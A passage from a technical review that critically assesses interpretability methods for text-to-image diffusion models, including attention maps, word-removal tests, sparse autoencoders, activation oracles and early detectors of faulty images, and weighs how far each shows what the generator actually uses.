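They tested it on photographs with known outlines. They encoded each photograph, added noise up to the halfway point, passed the result through a fast version of Flux and read off the maps. The scores are again intersection over union:

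| Method | One main object | Several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary attention maps from Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention on Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| DINO, a vision network that generates no images | 69.4 | not tested |

ConceptAttention is the better way to find out which patches the network represents as dog and which as sky. But it can't show which words produced the picture, because the concept tokens are designed not to influence the image, and these photographs weren't generated from prompts. DINO, which isn't an image generator, comes within two points on the single-object test. A high score on this kind of test means that a network can locate the dog, which it could do whichever word had put the dog there.

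### When the map and the picture disagree

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out one of the subjects in a prompt. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which the prompt asked for a cat and a frog but the picture contained only a cat. The attention map for "cat" highlighted the right region. The map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions, and the paper calls such maps "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations.

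This is unsurprising given the formulas, because the weights are never exactly zero. A heat map scaled to its own maximum therefore always has a bright spot, whether or not the image contains a frog. The unscaled peak is more useful, and Chefer and colleagues use it in their proposed repair. During the first half of the run, they find the subject whose map has the lowest peak and shift the latent slightly in the direction that raises that peak. With this change, both animals appeared. For pairs of animals, survey respondents chose the results over those of three alternatives in 91% of responses.

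Chefer and colleagues showed that the corrected maps coincide with the animals in the image. Their conclusion that the maps can count as faithful explanations seems premature, because they changed the latent, and that change may have produced both the frog and the attention to "frog".

A word's attention map can also highlight part of an image where the word has no visible effect. In *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Feng, He and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, and yellow leaked onto the tiles. Their fix computes the values from separately encoded phrases but still computes the attention weights from the full prompt. The yellow disappeared from the floor, although the map for "yellow" still faintly highlighted it. Roughly the same weights can therefore result in yellow tiles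 or plain ones, depending on the values they multiply.

Feng and colleagues also give an example of the opposite. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the maps for "bird" covered the bear's mouth as well as the bird, and the mouth came out shaped like a beak. So a developer can't dismiss a stray highlight either.

The text encoder can also mislead developers, because it blends each word with the ones before it. Feng and colleagues generated an image using only the tokens for "a red apple", taken from the encoding of the longer prompt "a green bag and a red apple". The image had a large solid green area. A map for "red" might therefore show correctly where that token acted, but lead a developer to blame "red" for an effect of "green".

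### Testing whether the word mattered

The most direct test is to remove the word and generate the picture again. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, found a way around the instability that had deterred Tang and colleagues. They run a deterministic sampler backwards from a real photograph, using its caption, to find the corresponding noise. Running the sampler forwards from that noise with the same caption almost always recovers the photograph, so if they leave out a word, they can attribute any change to the missing word.

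In one photograph a woman lies in a hospital bed. The attention map for "bed" highlights the bed, but omitting the word changes nothing, because the rest of the caption already implies one. Kong and colleagues propose a different measure, conditional mutual information, which they estimate as

$$\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid c,w)\big\|^2\,d\alpha .$$

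Here $c$ is the caption without word $w$, and $\alpha$ is the noise level on a logarithmic scale. This measure resembles the difference that guidance amplifies, but it compares the full prompt with a prompt lacking one word. It needs no access to attention layers. It was much better than attention at predicting how much the whole image would change. The two performed similarly on individual pixels. Both did well when the change stayed local and badly when dropping one word altered the entire scene.

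Word removal can also miss words that the network used. If "hospital" would have supplied a bed anyway, removing "bed" from the prompt leaves the bed in the picture, even if the network used that word in the original run. Kong and colleagues measure whether a word was needed given the others, which is usually what someone rewriting a prompt wants to know but is less helpful for someone tracing the mechanism.

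To test the mechanism, researchers can block attention inside the network without changing the prompt. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, did this to Stable Diffusion 3 on 553 prompts. At each step, they found the token that attracted the most attention in each head of a middle layer and forced its weight to nearly zero. The match between picture and prompt, as scored by CLIP, didn't measurably change, but the pictures did. In a stricter comparison on 64 prompts, blocking the most-attended token changed an image's appearance over six times as much as blocking a random one.

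So heavy attention had an effect, but not on what CLIP measures. For example, a dog could move to the other side of the picture without lowering the score. Wu and Summa blocked at most three layers, so the other layers could have compensated. Nearly all the blocked tokens came from the text, but they didn't establish which were meaningful words and which were padding, so their result doesn't settle whether the map for any particular word is faithful.

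In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the image's attention to text is divided among tokens in Qwen-Image. This generator puts the user's prompt into a fixed chat format, which adds five tokens after the prompt, such as the marker that ends the user's turn. On short prompts, 76% of the image's attention to text went to those five tokens. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, the share fell to 29%, but each of the five still received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary prompt token.

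They then ran a fast version of the model on "An apple" and on "A banana", and copied the attention computations from the banana run into the apple run, one head at a time. When they started with the heads that had the most attention on the prompt's words, the picture shifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model generates for an empty prompt, and no banana appeared. When they started with the heads that had the least attention on the words, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

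Blocking experiments suggest why. Stopping the five extra tokens from reading the prompt left the apple largely intact, while stopping them from reading the image destroyed the apple within the first two blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that the meaning of "apple" enters the image in the first block, that the extra tokens get it from the image in the second, and that later blocks read it from the extra tokens. If that is right, most of the 60 blocks averaged into the map for "apple" are ones where the word affects the image through the extra tokens, which the map doesn't show.

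Li and colleagues go further and call the heads that attend most to the prompt "causally inert", which overstates their result. Switching off the top quarter of these heads for the last 80% of the steps lowered the score by only 1.4 points on a test of whether the right objects appear, but the score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from 9.56 to 8.76. Their findings also seem to conflict with Wu and Summa's, since the most-attended tokens in Qwen-Image seem to hold the object's identity. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat format, so both findings may be correct for the generator tested. An auditor would have to repeat the test on the model being audited.

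Attention to a word is sometimes causal. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies a single head that handles words for where one shape stands relative to another. Removing that head's attention to the relation words reduced the share of images with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect.

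Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced a word's attention maps in one Stable Diffusion image with maps from another (*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*). When they imposed a dog's maps at every layer, a prompt for a rabbit couldn't fully turn the dog into a rabbit, so the maps influence content as well as position. They also trained small classifiers on the maps alone. Given the map for "car", the classifiers could often identify the car's colour from ten options, with 80% accuracy for orange but only 26% for green. A map labelled with one word can therefore contain information about another.

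A third kind of test compares the map with one from a randomised network. A randomised generator would produce no picture, so the tester would save the latents from a normal run, scramble the learned weights that compute queries and keys, and recompute the maps. If the map for "dog" still traced the dog, its shape would come from outlines already in the latent, and it would be little evidence of what the network had learned about the word. Tang and colleagues compared DAAM with a whole-image mask and with other segmentation methods, but neither comparison rules out this explanation for the map's shape.

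### Maps as pointers

The maps can still help someone decide where to look. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a visual tool for this purpose. It splits DAAM maps by step for 60 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16 seeds per prompt. A timeline shows how concentrated the maps are and how much they shift between steps. The user can stop at any step to compare the maps for two words, such as "bird" and "branch", and see their overlap and difference.

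Eight people tried the display in a pilot, and their median rating for the timeline was at least 4 out of 5. The pilot tested whether they could read the display, not whether they could use it to find the cause of a fault. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the maps as proof of causal grounding, and their instructions describe the panels only as summaries derived from attention.

Attention maps need only correlate with faults to help developers find faulty images, and there is evidence that the two do correlate. *Diffusion Probe* uses maps from early in generation to predict image quality, and detectors of unsafe content can use the same kind of correlation. Tang and colleagues generated images from 1,000 prompts that each named two objects. Both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of the images when the maps for the two objects overlapped little, but in only 10% to 36% when the maps overlapped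 heavily. A developer could use that overlap to choose which of several thousand images to inspect first.

They also tested one such lead with an intervention. When the prompt asked for a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel, and the shed looked dirty. They held the layout fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" and then to "wooden", and the shed turned grey and then wooden.

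## Do concepts found in the activations show what the model is using?

The developer who wonders why a shed looks dirty can also search the activations for something that represents dirt. Researchers have good tools for this and often find the concept. But activations can contain information the network never uses, so finding a concept there is only part of an explanation.

### What an accurate probe establishes

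Suppose the developer generates a few thousand pictures of sheds, labels each one dirty or clean, and saves one layer's activations $h$ from each run. The simplest probe fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{dirty}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the labels. If it also predicts the labels of new pictures, the activations contain information about dirt.

The generator may still not use that information. For example, suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where $h_2$ is 1 for every dirty shed and 0 for every clean one. If the rest of the network depends only on $h_1$, a probe that reads $h_2$ always classifies the shed correctly, but changing $h_2$ would not change the picture.

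The probe may also have learned something other than dirt. If most of the dirty sheds are in dark pictures, it can score well by detecting brightness. A large probe may also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the generator's activations. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished picture, so a probe powerful enough to carry out the sampling steps could answer any question about the picture from those two inputs, before the generator had computed anything. The developer therefore learns less about the generator from the accuracy of a more capable probe.

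### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept that somebody chose in advance. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get a list of concepts without choosing them first. This method is based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in a layer's activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time.

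Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the 1,280 numbers $x$ that a layer adds at each image position, converted them into 5,120 feature strengths $z$, and rebuilt $x$ from those:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

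Training sets the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, where $k$ is 10 or 20. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is $b$ plus a sum of at most 20 of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

Training minimizes

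$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat e\|^2,\qquad e=x-\hat x .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild that error from features that haven't been active for a long time, which gives these "dead" features a chance to become useful.

Neither term involves the finished image or later layers, so the autoencoder can learn features for variation that the network ignores. Each feature also has two sets of weights. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what changes when a researcher turns it up. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at when it is active, so even a name that fits those cases well can be a poor description of the column's effect.

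The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|x-\mathbb E[x]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a constant guess at the average. In the layer that Tinaz and colleagues chose for their interventions, it ranged from 51% to 63% on the prompted half of the guidance calculation. Over a third of the variation in that layer was therefore outside their features.

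A high score for explained variance isn't reassuring either, because an autoencoder can reach it with very few of its features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step generators. One explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features active in a sample of 256,000 image patches. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found something similar in FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. Over 99% of their features were dead, yet the autoencoders could explain more than 60% of the variance. The activations varied mostly along a few dozen directions, so a few features were enough to rebuild them fairly well. Rescaling all directions to the same variance before training brought the share of dead features below 30%.

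### How features get their names

A new feature has only an index number. To name their features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other vision networks to outline and label the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union above 50%.

Shabalin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what a feature's active regions have in common, using images in which those regions were painted blue. In a second call, the same model judged whether a single image fit the description, and its accuracy was the feature's interpretability score. Xu and colleagues represented each feature without a written name, by averaging the embeddings of the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly. The embeddings came from SigLIP 2, a network that places pictures and text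 in a shared space, so a user can type "red dress" and retrieve the feature whose patches match best.

All three methods name a feature after what tends to be in the picture when it is active. Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active in the same region, and they suggest one might represent "food" and another "round". A procedure that labels objects would call both "food". Other features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture contained. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features.

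Shabalin and colleagues also tried a dictionary whose entries are activations copied from the training data. It scored about as well for interpretability as the autoencoder, but its entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder had features for objects such as hats and faces. An auditor could therefore get two quite different lists of concepts for the same layer and be unable to choose between them using the score.

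### Features that change from step to step

A layer processes nearly pure noise early in a run and an almost finished picture late in the run. Its activations change as a result, so researchers have to decide whether a feature at one step is the same feature at another.

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last step, then matched features across steps by how similar their names were. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a single autoencoder for all steps of a PixArt model and added a scale and a shift that depend on the step. This modestly reduced the average error on new images, from 0.0123 to 0.0102.

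Yeung, Poduval and colleagues took another route in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. Much of an activation simply carries over from earlier in the run, and an autoencoder trained on whole runs spends many of its features on this. They sampled six steps from each run, fitted a linear prediction from each saved activation to the next, and trained on what the prediction missed:

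$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at the $i$th saved step. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder trained on whole runs, theirs explained less of the raw activations (47% against 58%) but more of these leftovers (31% against 18%).

They then tested both autoencoders on a change whose timing they controlled. Using 290 pairs of prompts, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four steps and tried to infer the timing from the five features that changed most. The residual version was right in 60% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The ordinary version was right in only 25% because it assigned nearly every switch to the first interval. An auditor who chose the autoencoder that reconstructed the activations better would usually have been wrong about when the change happened.

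Neither version showed what had changed. When a classifier was used to identify the kind of edit from five features, the residual version scored 0.513, where guessing gives 0.5. Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and whether they have any causal role.

### What happens when researchers change a feature

To test for a causal role, Tinaz and colleagues changed features during generation. For layout, they took ten kinds of object, such as dogs and apples, and tried to force each into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's feature directions inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. For style, they added one feature's direction $f$ at every position,

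$$x'_p=x_p+\beta_p f ,$$

where $\beta_p$ sets the strength at position $p$. They used features that they had associated with cartoons, paintings and beach scenes, and repeated both kinds of edit early, midway and late in the run.

| Stage of the run | Object in the intended quarter | Style edits that raised similarity to the target | Visual change from style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
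| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Layout edits would succeed 25% of the time by chance. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. Early edits could move objects, but early attempts to change the style rearranged the scene without applying the style. Middle edits changed the style and mostly kept the layout. Late edits affected only fine texture.

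The late success rate of 78% for style is compatible with that, because Tinaz and colleagues counted any increase in similarity as a success, and the average increase was only 0.006 for late edits, compared with 0.021 for middle ones. The layout figures are also hard to compare directly, because the strength setting was 4,000 early, 400 midway and 1,000 late. The middle edits already distorted the pictures, so making them stronger might not have helped, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of strength.

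These results also seem to conflict with the prompt-switching experiments of Görgün and colleagues, in which users had to add a style early. The models differ, and it is easier to increase similarity than to produce a picture that a classifier accepts. A direct edit to the activations might also work after a new prompt no longer does. The table is not enough to conclude that style is decided midway.

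When Shabalin and colleagues turned up a feature for anime style, it changed images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from prompts like "A person". An auditor who tested the feature only on prompts like the second would have wrongly concluded that the generator doesn't use it. In the same study, turning features down removed only small details.

Xu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 1,000 edits covering 100 target concepts. The feature whose patches best match the words was often a poor choice for editing, because a search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching gave larger average improvements with all 15 autoencoders on all three generators tested. On SANA-Sprint, the average improvement in the match between the edited region and the request rose by 40%. But the edits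 didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method selects features by what activates them, while side effects depend on what the features add to the network.

### Asking a language model about the activations

Yamamoto and colleagues built the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, which lets a user ask questions in ordinary language. It is a kind of probe, but a very large one that can answer questions nobody chose in advance. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 image patches into 64 vectors. These vectors replace 64 placeholder words in front of a question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

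Yamamoto and colleagues trained the oracle on about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 generated images. They trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some questions concern details that the prompt specified, such as what a person is repairing, and others concern details that it left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, the oracle has to predict the letter's colour.

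They tested each oracle on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new images. These are the results at step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

| What the model received with the question | Specified in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from a different run | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Decoded preview (separate vision-language model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

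In the first row, the oracle had no activations and had to guess, but it still answered over a third of the questions about open details correctly, even though Yamamoto and colleagues had tried to filter out guessable questions. The second row is a better control, because the oracle always had activations during training and may handle their absence badly. It shows that about 29 percentage points of the score on open details depend on having the right activations rather than those from some other ordinary run.

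The prompt alone doesn't explain the result either. On open details, the oracle beat both a language model given the prompt and a vision-language model given the prompt and the preview. The oracle therefore got information specific to the run that this vision-language model couldn't get from the preview.

This doesn't show that the generator had already computed the answer. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the oracle extensively for this task but used the vision-language model without further training. The preview is also an average over possible pictures, so it leaves out much of the noise, which helps determine the final picture under a deterministic sampler. The oracle may have learned to infer that picture from traces of the noise in the activations. Training a similar oracle on the latents themselves would test this. If it did equally well, the layers between the latents and the activations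 would have contributed little to the original oracle's accuracy.

The results at later steps fit the timing found with other methods. Accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6. Accuracy on materials and colours improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and on the number of objects between steps 13 and 21.

### Using the oracle to change the picture

Yamamoto and colleagues next trained a small set of extra weights inside the generator so that the oracle would give a chosen answer at step 6. To get pencil sketches, for example, they trained the weights until the oracle answered "Pencil" when asked about the medium. If the oracle had relied on a meaningless pattern in the activations, this training could have changed its answers without changing the pictures.

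Steering did change the pictures. At the tightest limit on how much the edited images could differ from the originals, it succeeded 40.6% of the time on average across eight attributes, compared with 16.4% for the same method with the vision-language model and decoded preview. The 40.6% average covers rates from 84% for watercolour to 22% for anime and pencil sketches. For minimal compositions the rate was 31%, below both alternatives tested. Yamamoto and colleagues chose the steering strength on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for scoring, so all these rates are probably somewhat too high.

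They also used the oracle to search for the parts of the generator that produce an attribute. They generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door. For each pair they measured how strongly the oracle favoured one answer over the other:

$$M=\log P(\text{red}\mid H)-\log P(\text{blue}\mid H),$$

where $H$ stands for the activations and each logarithm is an average per token of the answer. To find out how much a component contributes to $M$, they could have replaced its output in one run with its output in the other and measured the change. Doing this separately for 1,375 components takes a lot of computation, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients:

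$$\text{score}_c=\big(w_c(u_{\text{red}})-w_c(u_{\text{blue}})\big)\cdot\bar g_c .$$

Here $w_c(u)$ is the output of component $c$ for input $u$, and $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that output. The gradient measures how much $M$ changes when the output changes slightly. The components are attention heads (counted separately for image and text), attention biases and feed-forward layers.

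The bar on $\bar g_c$ means that the gradient is averaged over 32 points between the two inputs, because an estimate from a single gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose $M$ equals a component's output up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the output rises from 0 to 3. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect would be zero, although $M$ rose by 1. The average gradient over the interval is one third, which multiplied by 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

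High scores are only estimates, so Yamamoto and colleagues tested them by replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one run with those from the other run, at all 28 steps. Swapping 4 of the 1,375 components changed the attribute in 56.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% for random components of the same kinds. Swapping 32 changed it in 86.3% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random components. Each rate comes from 80 swaps, 16 for each of five attributes.

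This is strong evidence that the high-scoring components matter, but weaker evidence that they are specific to the attribute. Feed-forward layers in the first few blocks scored highly for every attribute, and swapping such a layer throughout a run may bring over much of the other picture.

In a further experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues tested this directly by training extra weights on only eight components at a time to change four attributes. Steering succeeded in 34.4% of images with the components found for the attribute in question, 16.9% with those found for a different attribute (the main subject of the picture), and 8.1% with random components. The right components did best for all four attributes, but the wrong ones succeeded about half as often on average. For turning doors blue, the success rates were 33% with the right components and 24.5% with the wrong ones.

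These results all come from one generator, with one training run for each oracle. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training questions and judged the main experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on more than 90% of the oracle's answers at step 6, but Yamamoto and colleagues didn't compare either model's verdicts with human judgments.

### Does a successful intervention identify the mechanism?

If adding a "dirt" direction to the generator's activations makes clean sheds dirty, the direction is enough to produce dirt. The generator may still produce dirty sheds in some other way without that addition. Many different changes can produce the same result, so success with one of them is limited evidence for any particular explanation.

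In steering experiments, Yamamoto and colleagues compared their oracle with Concept Sliders, a method that trains extra weights from pairs of text prompts and doesn't try to interpret activations. At the tightest limit on image change, Concept Sliders succeeded in only 16.8% of cases, far behind the oracle. At the loosest limit, it succeeded in 75.8%, close to the oracle's 81.2%.

Yeung and colleagues tried steering without a dictionary of features, by adding the average difference between the activations of two runs. At the larger of two fixed amounts of image change, this improved the match to the target prompt by 0.319, while steering with their own features improved it by 0.337. The margins of error were several times wider than this difference. The features may be right, but steering can't show that they are if a method without features does about as well.

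An edit can also push the network into states it never reaches by itself. Tinaz and colleagues needed very strong edits to move objects reliably, and they think this is because other connections carried information around the layer they edited. Swapping has an advantage here because every inserted value comes from a real run, but it transfers everything the component computed, including anything unrelated to the attribute.

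For the dirty shed, the most useful test would be to remove the dirt direction from runs in which dirt appeared by itself. If the sheds came out clean, the developer could repeat the test with a random direction of the same size and with the direction for darkness. If only removing the dirt direction produced clean sheds, including on new prompts, it would be hard to explain the result by darkness alone. If the dirt stayed, the network might still have used the direction, since other components can sometimes make up for a missing one.

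If a developer only wants clean sheds, turning the feature down is a useful repair as long as it works on many seeds and doesn't damage the pictures, even if "dirt" is the wrong name for the feature. A wrong name matters more when developers use autoencoders to erase unsafe concepts, because the edit may miss other forms of the same content.

### Would a random network pass the same tests?

A method for finding learned concepts should find far fewer of them in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports testing this on language models by training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. Several common quality measures didn't always distinguish these autoencoders from those for trained networks. One possible reason is that the input already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves.

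The same could happen in an image generator, because outlines already in the latent can shape features just as they can shape attention maps. A feature could match the outline of the sky and be named "sky" even if the layers' weights were random. The scrambled-weights test would work here too, by counting how many features still get names.

This explanation works less well for the first step. Tinaz and colleagues could already predict the rough layout then, when the latent was pure noise and had no outlines to preserve. Their predictions may instead have relied on typical layouts, since sky is usually at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom. Predicting the layout from the activations of another seed with the same prompt would show how much of the accuracy comes from these typical layouts.

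In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. They set either the feature directions or the weights that determine when features are active to random values and left them fixed, or they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. So even an intervention test may not distinguish learned features from partly random ones.

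Training could still change the directions in the third version, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to the starting point. Training can set that component freely in over 2,000 dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt the scores, but they don't show that the features are meaningless. They also come from language models, so an auditor would have to repeat the comparison on an image generator.

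### Concepts that the search misses

It is risky for safety auditors to conclude that a model lacks an unsafe concept because an autoencoder didn't find it. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, the TopK design that Tinaz and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues use, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so an autoencoder could miss unsafe content, which is usually rare.

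Training an autoencoder again from a different random start may reveal concepts that the first run missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two autoencoders trained this way on the same layer of a language model. Features with no counterpart in the other autoencoder were often quite interpretable. Naming the features can leave out more concepts. Xu and colleagues index a feature only if it is active in at least 64 different images from a fixed collection, so a search can't return a feature for something that appears in only 50 of them.

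The activation oracle also has blind spots. At step 6 it answered 55% of the questions about things specified in the prompt correctly, while a language model that read the prompt answered about 80% to 90% correctly. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy can't show whether the information was absent from the image activations or the oracle failed to read it. They also removed sexual and other unsafe prompts from three of their seven sources, and those three supplied nearly half of the training prompts. So a "no" from the oracle to a question about nudity would be weak evidence that the picture was going to be safe.

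## Can internal signals predict and explain faulty images?

The activation oracle could often predict a picture's contents after about a fifth of the run. Developers would like to predict faults this early too, so that they can stop a run that is going to leave out an object. They would also like to find out why the run went wrong and change the generator so that such faults happen less often. The evidence is much better for prediction than for explanation or repair.

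### Predicting a low score

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, trained a small network to predict the quality of an image from early attention maps. It receives the maps for the words of the prompt from about ten blocks of the generator, along with the step number. The training label is the finished image's score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. They trained on 15,000 photo captions and tested on 5,000 others, using runs of 25 steps:

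| Generator | Rank correlation, step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Better half against worse half, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Rank correlation is 1 if the probe puts the images in exactly the correct order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one. The last column is the chance that the probe ranks a random image from the better half above a random one from the worse half. The layout usually forms within the first few steps, which may be why accuracy rises so much between steps 1 and 5.

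These correlations are strong, but they don't show how well the probe detects faults, because an image just below the median may have nothing wrong with it. Cui and colleagues also chose test images with a wide range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than a generator's ordinary output.

The probe may also be detecting which prompts are hard. In Cui and colleagues' examples, it gives a low score to a picture of four giraffes looking around a rock and a high score to one of yellow tulips in a vase, a ranking that could be guessed from the prompts alone. To compare images from the same prompt, they ran ten seeds to step 5 and finished only the most promising one. On SDXL, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 for a random seed to 0.82. On FLUX, the score rose only from 1.02 to 1.06, so much of the probe's accuracy there may come from the prompt, or the seeds may differ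 less.

Choosing a seed this way took 43 seconds, while finishing all ten images took 147. But finishing all ten lets a user pick the image that actually scores highest. Cui and colleagues compare the quality of their choice only with that of a random seed, so it is unclear how much quality a user loses by using the faster method. In a user study, the probe matched people's preferences about three quarters of the time.

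### Predicting a missing object

A developer can act more easily on a prediction that a specific object, such as a teapot, will be missing than on a low score. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) presents HEaD+, a detector that makes such predictions. A language model first lists the objects in the prompt. Partway through the run, HEaD+ uses each object's attention map, the decoded preview and an encoding of the object's name to predict whether that object will appear. If it expects any object to be missing, it stops the run and starts again with another seed.

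The training data came from running Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 on 4,100 prompts with 11 seeds each. An object-detection network labelled each object as present or absent in the finished image, so HEaD+ learned to predict that network's labels, including its mistakes. Restarting with a different seed is a sensible strategy for these generators. With four objects in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27% of images and version 2 in 31%, but for 80% of the prompts at least one of the 11 seeds produced all four.

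The results on Stable Diffusion 2, with 50 steps per run, depend on when the detector makes its prediction:

| Step | Missing objects caught | Present objects wrongly flagged | Simulated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 16 | 64% | 6% | 30% |
| 25 | 77% | 7% | 14% |

A 10% error rate per object compounds when an image contains several objects. If the errors are independent, the detector at step 5 passes a complete image of four objects only 66% of the time ($0.90^4$), so it discards about a third of the good runs.

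The last column compares HEaD+ with finishing every image and checking it afterwards, using a simulation. The simulation seems to overstate the saving because, when an image fails, it gives the detector a chance to catch every object in the prompt, as though all of them were missing. It also understates the saving by counting a full run for each good image that the detector stops early. If each failed image lacks one object out of four, correcting both errors reduces the saving at step 5 from 38% to about 23%. Neither figure includes the time needed to check finished images, which would favour early detection.

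On a separate benchmark, each prompt named five objects. HEaD+ could try up to five seeds per prompt, evaluating each one halfway through generation. The share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with at least four of the objects rose from 11.7% to 19.5%. For PixArt-alpha, a transformer-based generator, it rose from 42.8% to 51.7%, although Betti and colleagues hadn't trained the detector on that model.

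Five half-finished runs take about as much computation as two or three full ones. A user could instead finish three images and keep the one with the most objects. If each seed succeeded independently, at least one of three Stable Diffusion 1.4 images would contain four of the objects about 31% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some prompts fail on nearly every seed, but judging finished images might still work better for the same amount of computation.

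Betti and colleagues also tested the detector with each input removed in turn. At step 25, the full detector caught 77% of missing objects. It caught 75% without the attention maps, but only 62% without the preview of the half-finished picture. Most of the useful information was therefore in the preview, which is easier to record than attention and easier for a person to check.

### Impossible images

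Some faults, such as a hand with six fingers, are wrong whatever the user asked for. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal and colleagues (2024) traced one way such images can arise. They trained a small diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It sometimes generated numbers in between, which never occurred in the training data.

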